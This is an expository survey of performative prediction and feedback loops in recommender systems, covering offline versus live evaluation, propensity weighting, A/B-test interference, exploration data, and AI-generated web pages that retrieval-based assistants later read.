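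Miller and colleagues also propose a method that first estimates the distribution map, then uses it to calculate the best model. In the coin example, engineers could deploy θ = 0 and θ = 0.5, observe that football followers click 70 and 80 per cent of the time, and calculate that ε is 0.2 and the optimal θ is 0.333. This is exploration with whole models instead of single items, since at least one of the two deployed models is not the current best guess.

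The estimate's accuracy depends on the assumed form of the map, and there is little real data to check that form against. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has recorded a real distribution map by deploying many models and observing the results. Researchers instead assume a response, sometimes adding it to a real dataset, as in the loan simulation. The theory can therefore predict what happens at a given sensitivity, but nobody has established how sensitive the users and producers of a large recommender are.

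### Accurate predictions that are still bad

Long before machine learning, economists debated whether a forecast can be accurate if people react to it. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such reactions make accurate economic forecasts generally impossible. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, proved that some forecasts remain correct after people react. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed that an algorithm can find such forecasts efficiently, however abruptly people respond. The result covers predictions that affect outcomes but not inputs.

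These forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events given a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the time. Perdomo also proves that a calibrated predictor can be stable and still have the highest possible performative risk. In an invented example, a video service gives ordinary promotion to any video it rates at exactly 50 per cent likely to succeed, and half of these succeed by luck. It promotes any video rated higher until it succeeds and hides any video rated lower. Rating every video at 50 per cent is calibrated but gives no information about which videos will succeed, while rating each at either 0 or 100 per cent would always be correct.

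A low performative risk does not make a model good for people. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes hospital models that predict whether a patient will die. A high predicted risk can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then confirms the prediction. Hospitals also use models to predict whether a patient will soon be readmitted. A high predicted risk prompts follow-up care, and if the care works, the prediction turns out to be wrong. Judged by performative risk, the mortality model looks better when it contributes to a death, and the readmission model looks worse when it helps prevent a readmission.

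Fybish and Susnjak report that Hardt and colleagues introduced the term "performative power" for how much a firm can change people's behaviour. The more of this power a firm has, the further it can steer a population toward outcomes that are more profitable for the firm.

Performative power is related to the sensitivity ε, but it measures the total effect available to the firm, while ε measures the effect per unit of change in the parameters and so depends on how the engineers scale them. In the coin example, θ can range from 0 to 1, so the firm can move football followers' click rate anywhere between 70 and 90 per cent. If ε were 0, the firm could not move the rate, and the ordinary, stable and optimal models would be identical.

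The Facebook and X experiments that changed people's feeds measured something close to performative power, but only for a few particular feeds. They can't show how much a company could change its users by choosing a ranking for that purpose.

### A world with memory

All the results on stable and optimal models so far assume that the same model always leads to the same data. Under this assumption, as Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. If a company switches from model A to model B and back again, the data under A must look the same both times.

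The assumption also leaves out how long the reaction takes. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic may settle within hours after a navigation app changes its routes, but loan applicants may take years to learn how a new scoring model works. Until they do, a model chosen to suit their eventual behavior is not the best one to use.

The assumption failed in the experiment on X. The chronological feed used the same rule for everyone, but the posts it showed depended on whether a person had the algorithm on for the previous seven weeks.

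Kehrenberg and colleagues describe an extension by Brown and colleagues, called stateful performative prediction, which drops the assumption. A transition map Tr(θ, Q) gives the next data distribution from both the deployed model θ and the current distribution Q. A model and a distribution form a stable pair if the model has the lowest loss on that distribution and deploying it leaves the distribution unchanged. A model's long-term performance is its loss on the distribution reached by keeping it deployed until the data stop changing.

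The coin example can be extended to show how much memory matters. Suppose the model raises football followers' click rate each period by only a quarter of the earlier amount, so that deploying θ = 0.2 raises it from 70 to 71 per cent instead of to 74. In one version, a quarter of the accumulated rise fades each period, as readers' habits might. In the other, none of it fades, as with articles that stay online and keep attracting readers. In both versions, the engineers retrain every period.

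| Retraining | θ, no memory | θ, effects fade | θ, effects stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2nd | 0.240 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 3rd | 0.248 | 0.218 | 0.221 |
| 10th | 0.250 | 0.243 | 0.310 |
| 20th | 0.250 | 0.249 | 0.500 |

When effects fade, the model reaches the same stable point as without memory, but more slowly. When effects stay, each retraining multiplies θ by 1.05. By the 20th retraining, every football follower clicks on the football story and nobody else does. The two versions with memory are identical for the first two retrainings and nearly identical at the third, so a short live test could not distinguish them.

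This is why modeling lasting outputs, such as published answers and shared code, requires the stateful version. Their effect depends on the total amount that has built up, which a map based only on the current model can't represent.

### Learning from limited samples

Repeated risk minimization assumes that engineers see the whole distribution each round, but in practice they see a sample. Random error in one model then affects the next round's data as well. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, worked out how the errors accumulate. With one parameter, if V_t is the variance of the model's error at round t, then

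V_{t+1} = J²V_t + Σ

where Σ is the variance from the new sample and J is how much the next model changes per unit of change in the current one. In the coin example J is 0.2, so the variance settles only 4 per cent above Σ. At J = 0.57 it settles about 49 per cent higher, and a correct confidence interval is about 22 per cent wider than one that ignores the earlier rounds.

Gao and colleagues simulated a lender whose interest rates drive away safer borrowers. J was about 0.57 by the later rounds. After 20 rounds, intervals meant to contain the target value 95 per cent of the time did so 88.8 per cent of the time if they ignored inherited error and 94.7 per cent if they included it. An interval calculated after the first round contained the stable value in 4.4 per cent of runs, because the model was still far from that value.

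They also applied the method to a language model that learns partly from its own output. A router chose whether a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered each question in a fast or a slow mode. The router made five choices per question, the system scored the resulting answers, and the mode of the best answer became the label for training the next router. A router that favours the slow mode produces more slow answers, so the best answer is more likely to be a slow one, which reinforces the preference.

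The effect was small. The router used the slow mode for 53 per cent of answers at the stable point, compared with 50 per cent at the start. Average utility, which rewards correct answers and penalises length, rose from 0.483 to 0.500. The feedback was so weak (J about 0.07) that ignoring inherited error made almost no difference. But a confidence interval from the first round still missed the stable point about 15 per cent of the time, instead of 5 per cent.

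The experiment was also designed to have no memory. Only the router learned, while the language model and the set of questions stayed fixed. The experiment shows that the theory can describe a system that trains on its own selections, but it gives little evidence about systems whose outputs change what people later ask or publish.

Companies often try a model on some users before giving it to everyone, and the two groups may react differently. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, derived limits on how much worse a model can do on the whole population than on the sample that trained it. In the worst case, the sample makes the predictions come true while the population does the opposite. For example, drivers in San Francisco might do what a navigation app predicts during a trial, while drivers in the rest of the Bay Area do the opposite. The limits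 get looser as more people in the sample react, so a model that changes its sample more gives less reliable information about everyone else.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrated this with German labour market records of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, the records of 1,816 of them (3 per cent) had changed in at least one way. With 95 per cent confidence, a model's loss on the population would exceed its loss on the sample by at most 0.3, and 0.29 of that came from the 3 per cent whose records had changed. This guarantee is weak, because a model that predicts 50 per cent for everyone has a loss of only 0.69. The records also contain no past predictions, so the changes are only a proxy for reactions to a model.

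They recommend using the first model, trained before anyone reacted, for new people, and using later samples only to estimate how strongly people react. This gives the tightest guarantee, but not necessarily the best model. In the coin example, where everyone reacts in the same way, retraining from 0.2 to 0.25 lowers the performative risk.

### Telling self-caused drift from outside change

Engineers who see their data change can't assume that their model caused it, and ordinary drift detectors only report that the data have changed.

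Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, call change from outside "intrinsic drift" and change that predictions cause "performative drift". To separate them, they propose a test called CheckerBoard, which temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern. It works roughly as follows:

1. The test divides the range of an input into blocks and gives every case in a block the same prediction, whatever the model would have predicted.
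2. After a set number of cases, it swaps the predictions, so that blocks labelled 1 become 0 and the reverse.
3. Within each period, it compares how common the cases in each block were at the start and at the end.
4. It checks statistically whether blocks grew more when they received one prediction than when they received the other.

Suppose spammers send more of whatever gets through a filter. A given kind of message will become more common while the filter passes it and stop increasing when the filter blocks it. An outside trend, such as more mail before a holiday, would continue however the filter labeled the messages.

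Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method on artificial streams of 100,000 cases, with 50 runs for each setting. It detected performative drift more often with longer periods, and often missed weak effects with short ones. False alarms occurred in 0 to 20 per cent of runs, depending on the experiment. They call this promising, but they had set the test to a significance level of 1 per cent, so false alarms should have occurred in only about 1 per cent of runs.

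The test also has a drawback, because users get arbitrary predictions while it runs. Gower-Winter and colleagues tried sending only some cases to the test and the rest to an ordinary model, but detection became less reliable as the model's share grew.

An A/B test of a recommender usually misses changes in the content that the test groups share. Switching everyone's rankings back and forth over time could reveal such changes, if producers respond before the next switch. A newspaper might have to keep each ranking in place for months to detect its sports editor's response.

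## What offline evaluation missed and how live tests found it

A newspaper can't run every candidate ranking for months, so engineers compare most versions on old logs and test only a few live. Peska and Vojtas (2020), in *Off-line vs. On-line Evaluation of Recommender Systems in Small E-commerce*, scored 800 variants of a recommender on the logs of a Czech travel agency and tried 12 on the agency's visitors. If engineers reject a good version because it scored poorly offline, it never reaches users, so no live test will correct the mistake.

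### Hiding clicks and predicting them

The standard offline test has four steps:

1. Engineers take a log of what each user clicked, bought or watched.
2. They hide part of it, such as a fifth of each user's items or only the latest one.
3. They train the recommender on the rest and have it list items for each user.
4. They score each list by how many hidden items it contains and how high it ranks them.

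Suppose a reader clicked on ten articles and the test hides two. The recommender trains on the other eight and lists five articles. If one hidden article is third on the list and the other isn't listed, the recall (the share of hidden articles found) is 1/2, the precision (the share of listed articles that were hidden) is 1/5, and the reciprocal rank (one divided by the position of the first hidden article) is 1/3. Another common score, nDCG, gives more credit the closer a hidden article is to the top. Engineers average the scores over all readers and prefer the recommender with the highest average.

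The offline test checks whether a recommender can predict clicks that were hidden from it, so recommending an article the reader never saw counts as a wrong answer at any rank. If all five listed articles are ones the reader would love but never came across, the list scores zero. The test therefore undervalues recommenders that find things users did not already know about, which is much of the reason for having a recommender.

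The test also favours recommenders that resemble the old one, because the old system's choices affect which clicks are counted as correct answers. After one day at the imaginary newspaper, the log held 112 clicks on football and 8 on politics, although readers liked both equally. A new recommender that lists only football could find up to 93 per cent of the hidden clicks, while one that lists only politics could find at most 7 per cent.

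Finally, the test treats user behaviour as if it did not change over time. If engineers hide clicks at random, the recommender may train on Thursday's clicks and then "predict" Tuesday's. Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, point out that hiding each user's latest item has the same flaw, because users' histories end on different dates and one user's training data can postdate another's test item. They counted how often people viewed two items in a sequence nobody had followed before. These new sequences became less common over time but levelled off at a fairly high rate. Behaviour therefore kept changing, which makes a test that lets in future data easier than the live task.

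The amount of training history can also change which method scores better offline. Hidasi and Czapp compared a neural network with a simpler method that looks for similar past sessions. The network ranked the hidden item in its top five 5.7 per cent more often than the simpler method when both trained on the full log, but 29.6 per cent less often when both trained on the last 14 days.

Some researchers save computing time by ranking the hidden item against 100 random items instead of the whole catalogue. An item that a recommender ranks 1,490th out of 10,000 then has more than a 90 per cent chance of appearing in the top 20, because only about 15 of the 100 random items will rank above it. Hidasi and Czapp show that this shortcut can change which recommender scores best.

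Engineers can keep future data out of the training set by training only on data from before a certain date and testing on everything after it. They can also rank the whole catalogue. But the clicks after that date are reactions to the old recommender, so the test doesn't measure how readers or editors would respond to the new one.

### A perfect recommender that loses to a popularity list

Researchers need to know what users would have thought of the items they never saw to find out how far missing data distort the scores. *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results* (Tian and Ekstrand, 2020) used simulation to get this information. Tian and Ekstrand gave each simulated user a full set of liked items, then drew a smaller set of consumed items to serve as the log. They tuned the simulations to resemble MovieLens film ratings, Amazon music ratings and 5.1 million purchases on the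 games service Steam.

They then hid a fifth of each user's logged items and compared two recommenders that each listed 50 items. One was an oracle with access to each user's true likes, and the other gave everyone the most popular items. They ran the comparison 100 times for each of the 12 combinations of the three datasets, two rules for how likes arise, and two rules for which likes end up in the log.

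In nine of the 12 combinations, the oracle won at least 86 per cent of runs on every score. Most failures came when popular items were more likely to enter the log. In the combination that best matched the Steam data, the oracle won every run on precision and 85 per cent on nDCG, but only 5 per cent on recall and none on reciprocal rank. Tian and Ekstrand consider this their most realistic case, because the other two datasets leave out users with few ratings. With the same rules on the film data, the oracle lost every run on all four scores, but those rules fitted the film data worse than the alternatives.

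A perfect recommender can score lower than a bestseller list in an offline test. Suppose a player would enjoy 200 games and has bought ten of them, mostly famous ones, and the test hides two of those purchases. The perfect recommender lists 50 of the 192 enjoyable games left after excluding the eight visible purchases. On average, its list will contain about 0.5 of the two hidden games. A list of 50 bestsellers may well contain both and so score nearly four times as high, even if the player would dislike 30 of the 50.

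The simulated users never bought anything they disliked, and the result depended heavily on the assumptions and the score, so it doesn't show that popularity lists usually win unfairly. In every simulation, however, missing data lowered precision more for the oracle than for the popularity list, so the better a recommender is at finding unfamiliar items, the more an offline test is likely to underrate it.

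### The same recommenders offline and live

*Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch* (2014) compared several recommenders on a real Swiss news site and found a reversal like the one in the simulation. Recommending the most popular stories was the best strategy on old data and the worst with live readers. In the live test, a recommender that built a profile of each reader during the visit raised the click-through rate (the share of recommendations that people click) by up to 35 per cent, and visits became 2.5 times as long.

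Maksai, Garcin and Faltings (2015) offer an explanation in *Predicting Online Performance of News Recommender Systems Through Richer Evaluation Metrics*. A popular story is an accurate prediction because many people read it, but recommending it has little effect because they have already found it elsewhere. Their offline data, also from swissinfo.ch, came from readers browsing without any recommender, so an earlier recommender can't have biased it. The problem was that the offline test gave full credit for predicting clicks that would have happened anyway.

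Maksai and colleagues then tried to predict the live click-through rate from several offline scores. Accuracy helped, but so did measures of how much recommendations differed between readers and of how unexpected yet useful they were. The method needs some live data from the site to set the weights, so it can't replace live tests, though it can reduce their number.

Kasalický, Alves and Kordík (2023), in *Bridging Offline-Online Evaluation with a Time-dependent and Popularity Bias-free Offline Metric*, compared offline and live results on five commercial services: shops for liquor, pet supplies and fashion, a supplier of African goods, and a video service. On each, they ran five versions of one recommender for 18 days. The version with the best ordinary recall performed best live in 12.86 per cent of cases, compared with the 20 per cent expected from picking one of the five at random.

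When they predicted each item only from the user's earlier ones and gave less credit for popular items, the figure rose to 34.29 per cent. The two percentages match 9 and 24 out of 70 cases, from 14 list lengths tried on each of five services. Results for different list lengths on the same service are surely related, so the evidence is weaker than 70 independent cases would provide. The better score was also the best of 42 variants, chosen after the live results were known. The study supports correcting for time and popularity, but the same correction may help less elsewhere.

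Offline and live results sometimes agree. At the travel agency, Peska and Vojtas found that ranking scores such as nDCG correlated with live results for visitors who had viewed few tours. Novelty and variety mattered more for visitors who had viewed more. They had expected a small shop to be less affected by missing data, because visitors can find most tours by searching and no tour is as famous as a blockbuster film. They also mention a 2017 job recommendation contest in which most teams invited to a live round kept their offline performance.

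### Correction by propensity

Engineers can correct for the old system's choices if they logged its propensities, the probabilities with which it chose to show the items it showed. The correction gives more weight to showings that the new system would make more often and less weight to those it would make less often. Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018), in *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, describe the method as used at the advertising company Criteo. The estimated click rate of a new policy, meaning a rule for choosing what to show, is

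estimate = (1/n) Σ_i [π_new(a_i | x_i) / π_old(a_i | x_i)] · r_i

Here n is the number of logged showings, a_i is the item shown in situation x_i, and r_i is 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not. π_old is the propensity, and π_new is the probability that the new policy would have shown the same item.

Suppose the old policy shows item A 90 per cent of the time and item B 10 per cent. In 1,000 showings, A gets 90 clicks from 900 and B gets 20 from 100, so the old click rate is 110/1,000 = 0.11. The new policy reverses the shares:

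| Item | Clicks in the log | Weight | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.111 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 | 180 |

The estimate is 190/1,000 = 0.19, the click rate the new policy would get if A's click rate stayed at 10 per cent and B's at 20 per cent.

The estimate depends almost entirely on 20 clicks. With a true rate of 20 per cent, the number of clicks in 100 showings typically varies by about 4, and each click counts nine times, so the estimate typically varies by 0.036. An estimate from a live test of the new policy with 1,000 showings would typically vary by 0.012. Engineers would need more than eight times as many logged showings to match that precision.

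Real services choose whole lists rather than single items, which makes the weights far more extreme. There are about 940 billion ways to fill five places from 250 articles, so the old system may have had almost no chance of producing a list that the new system favours. Engineers often cap the weights to reduce this problem, but the cap introduces a new error. With a cap of 5 in the example, B's clicks count for 100 instead of 180, and the estimate falls to 0.11, the same as the old click rate. The estimated improvement disappears because the cap lowers the weights of items that the new system shows much more often than the old one did.

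Gilotte and colleagues at Criteo looked for a cap that would let them detect a 1 per cent improvement. Random variation was low enough only with caps below about 100, but they would have needed a cap above 10²³ to guarantee that the error from capping was also small enough.

A common adjustment divides the capped estimate by the average capped weight. In the example, the average is 0.6, so the result is 0.11/0.6 = 0.183, close to the true value. The adjustment assumes that the part of the data lost to the cap resembles the rest, which may be wrong if, say, frequent and occasional customers behave differently. Gilotte and colleagues therefore developed versions that adjust separately for different situations.

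No adjustment helps if the old policy never showed B. The log then contains 1,000 showings of A with about 100 clicks, and each click has a weight of 0.1/1, so the estimate for the new policy is 10/1,000 = 0.01. Like the ordinary hide-and-predict test, the formula counts missing data as failures, as if nobody would ever click on B.

Propensities also don't account for the feedback loop. The log records how readers reacted to B when it filled one showing in ten, but the new policy would use it for nine in ten. If readers tire of B and its click rate falls to 12 per cent, the new policy's overall click rate would be 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.12 = 0.118, barely higher than the old policy's. In the terms of performative prediction, the new model would change the data, and the method can only reweight data that the old model caused.

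### Two systems learning from one log

An A/B test avoids many of these problems because live users react to the new system. But if both versions retrain on the two groups' combined logs, each learns from the other's choices.

*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2024) gives the example of a platform testing a ranking that puts more weight on watch time. The new ranking shows more long videos, and these enter the log that both groups' models train on. If the groups are the same size, and the new ranking shows long videos 60 per cent of the time and the old one 20 per cent, both models train on data with 40 per cent long videos, a mixture that neither ranking would produce on its own.

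*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Cong and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error symbiosis bias. A company wants to compare giving everyone the new system with giving everyone the old one, but in the test each system has access to data it would lack if it ran alone.

Brennan and colleagues looked for this effect in a field experiment on a large commercial recommender with millions of users. The company assigned whole countries to either the existing algorithm or a new version that boosted recently published content. Users in control countries also engaged more with recent content if their country's tastes overlapped with those of the treated countries. The likely reason is that treated users' clicks taught the shared system which new items were good, and it then recommended those items in control countries too.

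Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is a correlation. Countries with similar tastes might have become more interested in new content for another reason, such as a big event. But a shared event should also have produced the pattern among the treated countries, where the correlation was close to zero. Data leaking from the treated group to the control group explains both results better.

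They also compared three ways to reduce the bias:

- In a data-diverted experiment, each algorithm trains only on data from its own group. A version with 5 per cent of the users then learns from 5 per cent of the data, which may make it look worse than it would be after a full launch. Comparing two groups of equal size, with the remaining users outside the analysis, puts both versions at the same disadvantage.
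- In a user-corpus co-diverted experiment, the company splits both users and items at random, and each group of users sees only its own group of items. This separates the data more strictly but leaves each algorithm with a smaller catalogue.
- In a cluster-randomised experiment, the company puts groups of similar users, such as countries, into the same version. The algorithms still share a log, but users in one version have little influence on recommendations in the other. The fewer and larger the clusters, the less precise the result.

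In a simulation with 100 users and 1,000 items, the ordinary test was biased for most pairs of algorithms. In the worst cases it overstated almost tenfold how often users took up an algorithm's recommendations. All three designs reduced the bias. At the main setting reported, co-diversion reduced it most and clustering least, but clustering had the advantage of not creating a new bias in the opposite direction by taking data or items away.

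Co-diversion might also show how producers respond. If a company assigned whole producers instead of single items to the two groups, each producer's audience would depend on only one ranking, and producers could adapt to it. The drawback, which Hron and colleagues identified, is that every producer would lose part of their audience during the test.

Si proposes keeping the shared log but weighting each record when training the two models. A separate model estimates the probability that a record came from the new version's group, and the record's weight for training the new version is that probability divided by the group's share of users. In the video example, a long video came from the new version's group with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75, so its weight is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. This raises the share of long videos from 40 per cent in the log to the new version's 60 per cent. For the old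 version, the weight is 0.5 and the share falls to 20 per cent. Brennan and colleagues warn that these probabilities may be hard to estimate.

### When a test with shared data picks the right winner

Separating the data is expensive for a company that runs many tests at once, because it has to train and store separate models for each test. In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, Li, Wang and Wang (2025) therefore asked when companies can do without separation. A company that only needs to choose between two versions can tolerate a wrong estimate of the difference between them, as long as the estimate still favors the better one.

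Researchers found that a test with shared data still picks the right winner when the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much, but picks the wrong one when it is worse because it explores too little.

Imagine a news app that gets two new stories every day, one with a click rate of 10 per cent and the other with 20 per cent. Recommender M explores moderately, showing a random story one time in ten and otherwise the one with the better record. Recommender N never explores, and on one day in four it gets stuck with the worse story after an unlucky start. Recommender H shows a random story half the time. Leaving aside the clicks lost early each day while the systems learn, their click rates are:

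| Recommender | Exploration | Running alone | Sharing data with M |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | One showing in ten | 19.5% | |
| N | None | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| H | Every second showing | 17.5% | 17.5% |

In a test against M, N learns from M's random showings which story is better and then shows only that story. Its click rate is 20 per cent, so it appears to beat M. Once the company gives N to everyone, no model shows random stories any more, and the click rate falls to 17.5 per cent. H loses clicks by showing random stories, and M's data doesn't change that, so the test correctly ranks H below M.

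Li and colleagues prove versions of both results for several standard algorithms. They measure performance by regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best item. When a greedy algorithm like N runs alone, its regret grows in proportion to the number of users, T. When it shares data with an algorithm that explores, its regret stays below a fixed limit. The true difference between the two algorithms grows like T, while the measured difference has the wrong sign and grows only like log T. Going from a thousand users to a million makes the true difference a thousand times larger but only doubles the measured one.

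They also propose a check that fits the usual way of launching a new version, which is to raise its share of users in steps. If the average result over all users gets worse as the version that seems better gets more users, the test has probably picked the wrong winner. In the example, each increase in N's share leaves fewer M users to explore, so N gets stuck more often. Something outside the test, such as a week with little news, might also lower the average, so a company would have to rule that out before relying on the check.

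The analysis assumes a fixed set of options to learn about and does not cover users whose tastes change or producers who respond to the recommender. Its conclusion about which algorithm performs best therefore applies only to feedback that passes through the logged data.

### Paying for exploration

When two algorithms in a test learn from shared data, only the one that explores gets worse results from exploring, but both learn from the data it produces. Li and colleagues compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a resource because everyone shares the damage. Ordinary A/B tests therefore make exploration look less valuable than it is, so a company that always launches the apparent winner may gradually remove exploration from its recommender.

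The benefit of exploration is also hard to measure, because showing new items more often will get them more clicks even if the extra showings reveal nothing useful. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) proposes a solution for a video platform where a small part of the catalogue receives most interactions. A new video gets exploration traffic only until it reaches a set number of positive interactions, called the graduation threshold. After that, it competes without exploration traffic, and only this later period counts towards the success of exploration.

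The paper's measure, the "discoverable corpus", is based on how many interactions each video receives after exploration. Suppose the threshold is 100 interactions and two new videos reach it. Over the following months, one collects 5,000 more and the other collects 3. A plain count would credit exploration with 100 interactions for each video, but the discoverable corpus includes only the first, which users kept watching after the extra showings stopped.

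A larger set of successful videos benefits a platform only if users watch more as a result. Brennan and colleagues cite studies that hid random parts of a catalogue from users and found that outcomes improved roughly in proportion to the catalogue's size. If the same relation held for videos found through exploration, a company could estimate the value of exploration from the number of videos exploration adds. But a random part of a catalogue includes established hits, so its average video may be worth more to users than one newly found through exploration.

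Exploration also improves later offline tests. The most thorough way is to insert items at random, which gives every item in a pool the same chance of being shown. In *KuaiRand*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) released such data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with more than 300 million daily users. Over about two weeks, each time the app built a list of recommendations for a selected user, it had a fixed chance of replacing one video with a random one from a pool of 7,583, without the user's knowledge.

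The published data contain 1,186,059 random showings to 27,285 users and record 12 kinds of reaction to each, such as clicks, likes and viewing time. Each video was shown an average of 156 times, so a researcher can estimate a click rate of around 10 per cent with a typical error of 2.4 percentage points. Each user saw an average of 43 random videos, so a researcher can also test recommendations for a single user on videos that the ordinary recommender did not select.

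Earlier datasets of this kind had larger gaps. In one from Yahoo, 5,400 people each rated ten random items, and another contains ratings of random items from only 290 people. Two others have millions of random showings but don't identify users, so researchers can't use them to test recommendations based on a person's history.

Kuaishou kept the insertion rate secret for commercial reasons, but the published totals show roughly how much users could have lost. Users in the dataset saw between two and three random videos a day, compared with about 380 ordinary recommendations. Even if the random videos had been worthless to them, they would have lost less than 1 per cent of their feed. The loss per user could be larger at a newspaper that shows only one recommendation on a page, because a random article would replace it.

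KuaiRand still leaves gaps in the log. The users' ordinary recommendations came from about 32 million videos, more than 4,000 times as many as the random pool, so most videos still have no random showings. The sample also favours heavy users, because the researchers removed everyone who had seen fewer than ten random videos. And the reactions were recorded in spring 2022, when random videos were a tiny part of the feed, so they predate any changes a new recommender would cause.

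### Keeping some users on the old version

A company can look for effects that appear slowly with a long-running holdout, a small group of users who keep the old version for months after everyone else has switched. An ordinary A/B test lasting a few weeks may end before users tire of a new ranking or come to like what it shows them. With a holdout, the company can keep measuring the difference after launch. If the new version raises clicks by 2 per cent, the company gives up about 0.02 per cent of all clicks by keeping 1 per cent of users on the old one.

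Keeping the holdout small limits how much the company gives up, but it also makes symbiosis bias worse. If the old version continues to retrain on the shared log, 99 per cent of its data come from the new version's users, and the two may become more alike while the company is comparing them. If it trains only on the holdout's data, it has a hundredth of the usual amount and will probably get worse. Freezing the old model avoids both problems, but it then falls behind as new items arrive, so the new version's lead would grow even if it had no lasting effect on users.

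Holdout users, like the groups in an ordinary A/B test, choose from the same stories as everyone else, so a holdout can't show how the new ranking changed what producers make. To measure that effect, the newspaper would need a comparison group with its own supply of stories, such as another newspaper that has its own editors and uses the old ranking.

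## Generated documents and code that models later read

A recommender changes the supply of stories only if an editor or some other producer reacts to it. A language model adds to the supply more directly, because people publish what it writes, and it can read those pages later when it answers someone else. Suppose the owner of a small blog asks an AI assistant for the best cheap headphones. The answer could travel like this:

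1. The assistant searches the web, reads ten pages and recommends five headphones. Researchers call this method, in which a model fetches documents and answers from them, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).
2. The blogger has the assistant expand the answer into an article and publishes it.
3. A search engine copies the article into its index, the database in which it looks up pages.
4. A month later, a stranger asks the same assistant a similar question, and its search returns the blog article among ten results.
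5. The assistant reads the article as if it were an independent review, and may cite it.

This loop changes only the documents, since nobody retrains the model between the first step and the last. It therefore differs from model collapse, the loss of variety that training on generated text can cause. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, call a page like the blog article a self-authored reference, meaning a document that a model wrote from its own answer and later retrieves.

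The assistant's list varies from one request to the next. If a pair of headphones is on half of the lists, chance determines whether it is on the one the blogger publishes. If it is, every later search that finds the article gives the assistant one more reason to recommend that pair. Chance had a similar effect on the recommender that stopped showing item B after an unlucky start. The size of the effect here depends on how many generated pages exist, how often search returns them and how much the model relies on them.

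### How much generated text there is to find

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 24 per cent of crawlable web pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. They sampled 5,118,347 pages from 71 snapshots by Common Crawl, an organisation that archives the public web. The share was close to zero before 2022. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

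AI detectors flag some human writing and miss some generated text, so the share of pages a detector flags is not the share that AI wrote. To measure false alarms, Visokay and colleagues ran their main detector, an open version of Pangram, on 30 snapshots from before 2022, when the web held almost no generated text. It flagged 4.5 per cent of English pages and 28.5 per cent of pages that mixed English with another language. To measure misses, they ran it on text known to come from AI. It caught about 72.5 per cent of the fully generated English texts but only 36.3 per cent of the generated texts in other languages.

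With these two rates, one can work back to the true share. If the detector flags 27 per cent of English pages, the share p that AI helped to write satisfies

0.27 = 0.725p + 0.045(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.33. The actual model is more elaborate. It estimates error rates separately for different kinds of page, lets them shift after 2021, and carries the uncertainty into the result, giving an interval of 22.9 to 24.4 per cent for the whole web.

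That interval is probably too narrow. The catch rate comes from test collections in which some of the text is from 2023 models. If the detector caught only 60 per cent of the generated English text now on the web, the same 27 per cent flag rate would mean a generated share of 41 per cent. The model allows for some change in the catch rate, but the web data can't separate that from a change in the amount of generated text. A second detector was meant to check the English pages independently, but it did hardly better than chance on real web pages, so the estimate depends mostly on the first detector.

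Errors of this size are too small to explain the differences between kinds of site. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, which scores a site highly if other well-linked sites link to it. Generated text appeared on 11.6 per cent of pages on the highest-ranked sites, such as Wikimedia and the European Union's, and on 27.5 per cent of pages on the lowest-ranked, which mostly belong to small businesses, local organisations and private people. Adjusting for language, page length and type of web address barely changed the gap. An assistant whose search engine favours well-linked sites might therefore retrieve less generated text than the average suggests. The estimate also excludes pages behind logins and pages with under 500 characters of text, so it omits most social media posts.

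AI's share of newly published articles is often higher than its share of the whole web, because the web still holds older pages written by people. If a site with 900 human-written pages adds 100 new ones and AI writes half of them, AI has written 50 per cent of the new pages but 5 per cent of the site. Visokay and colleagues cite a count by Graphite, the company where Druck and Smith work, in which AI was the main writer of nearly half of new English-language articles. They also cite a study of pages saved by the Internet Archive, which estimated that AI had written or helped to write about 35 per cent of new English pages by mid-2025.

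Graphite found that the generated share of new articles stopped rising in early 2025. This is consistent with faster growth across the whole web, because the share of new articles was still climbing during the first of the two periods and stayed near its peak during the second. More of what joined the web in the second period was therefore generated. The counts also differ in language and definition. Graphite looked only at English, and the whole-web share for pages entirely in English is 32.8 per cent.

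The share of new articles that are AI-generated isn't always high. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) checked 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025, in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. An AI detector flagged 9.1 per cent of them as partly or fully generated, and only 1.7 per cent at papers with a circulation above 100,000.

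None of these counts measures what an assistant reads. Druck and Smith came closer by collecting the pages that ChatGPT cited in answer to about 1,000 questions. In June 2026, the detector GPTZero classified 42.7 per cent of those pages as generated, about four points more than in January. The figure for the whole web is 24 per cent, but the difference may reflect the choice of questions more than a preference for generated pages. Of the questions, 843 ask for comparisons of named things such as products or restaurants, and marketers publish lists for such questions in the hope of being cited. The share of generated pages was 45.8 per cent for these questions and 27.5 per cent for the others.

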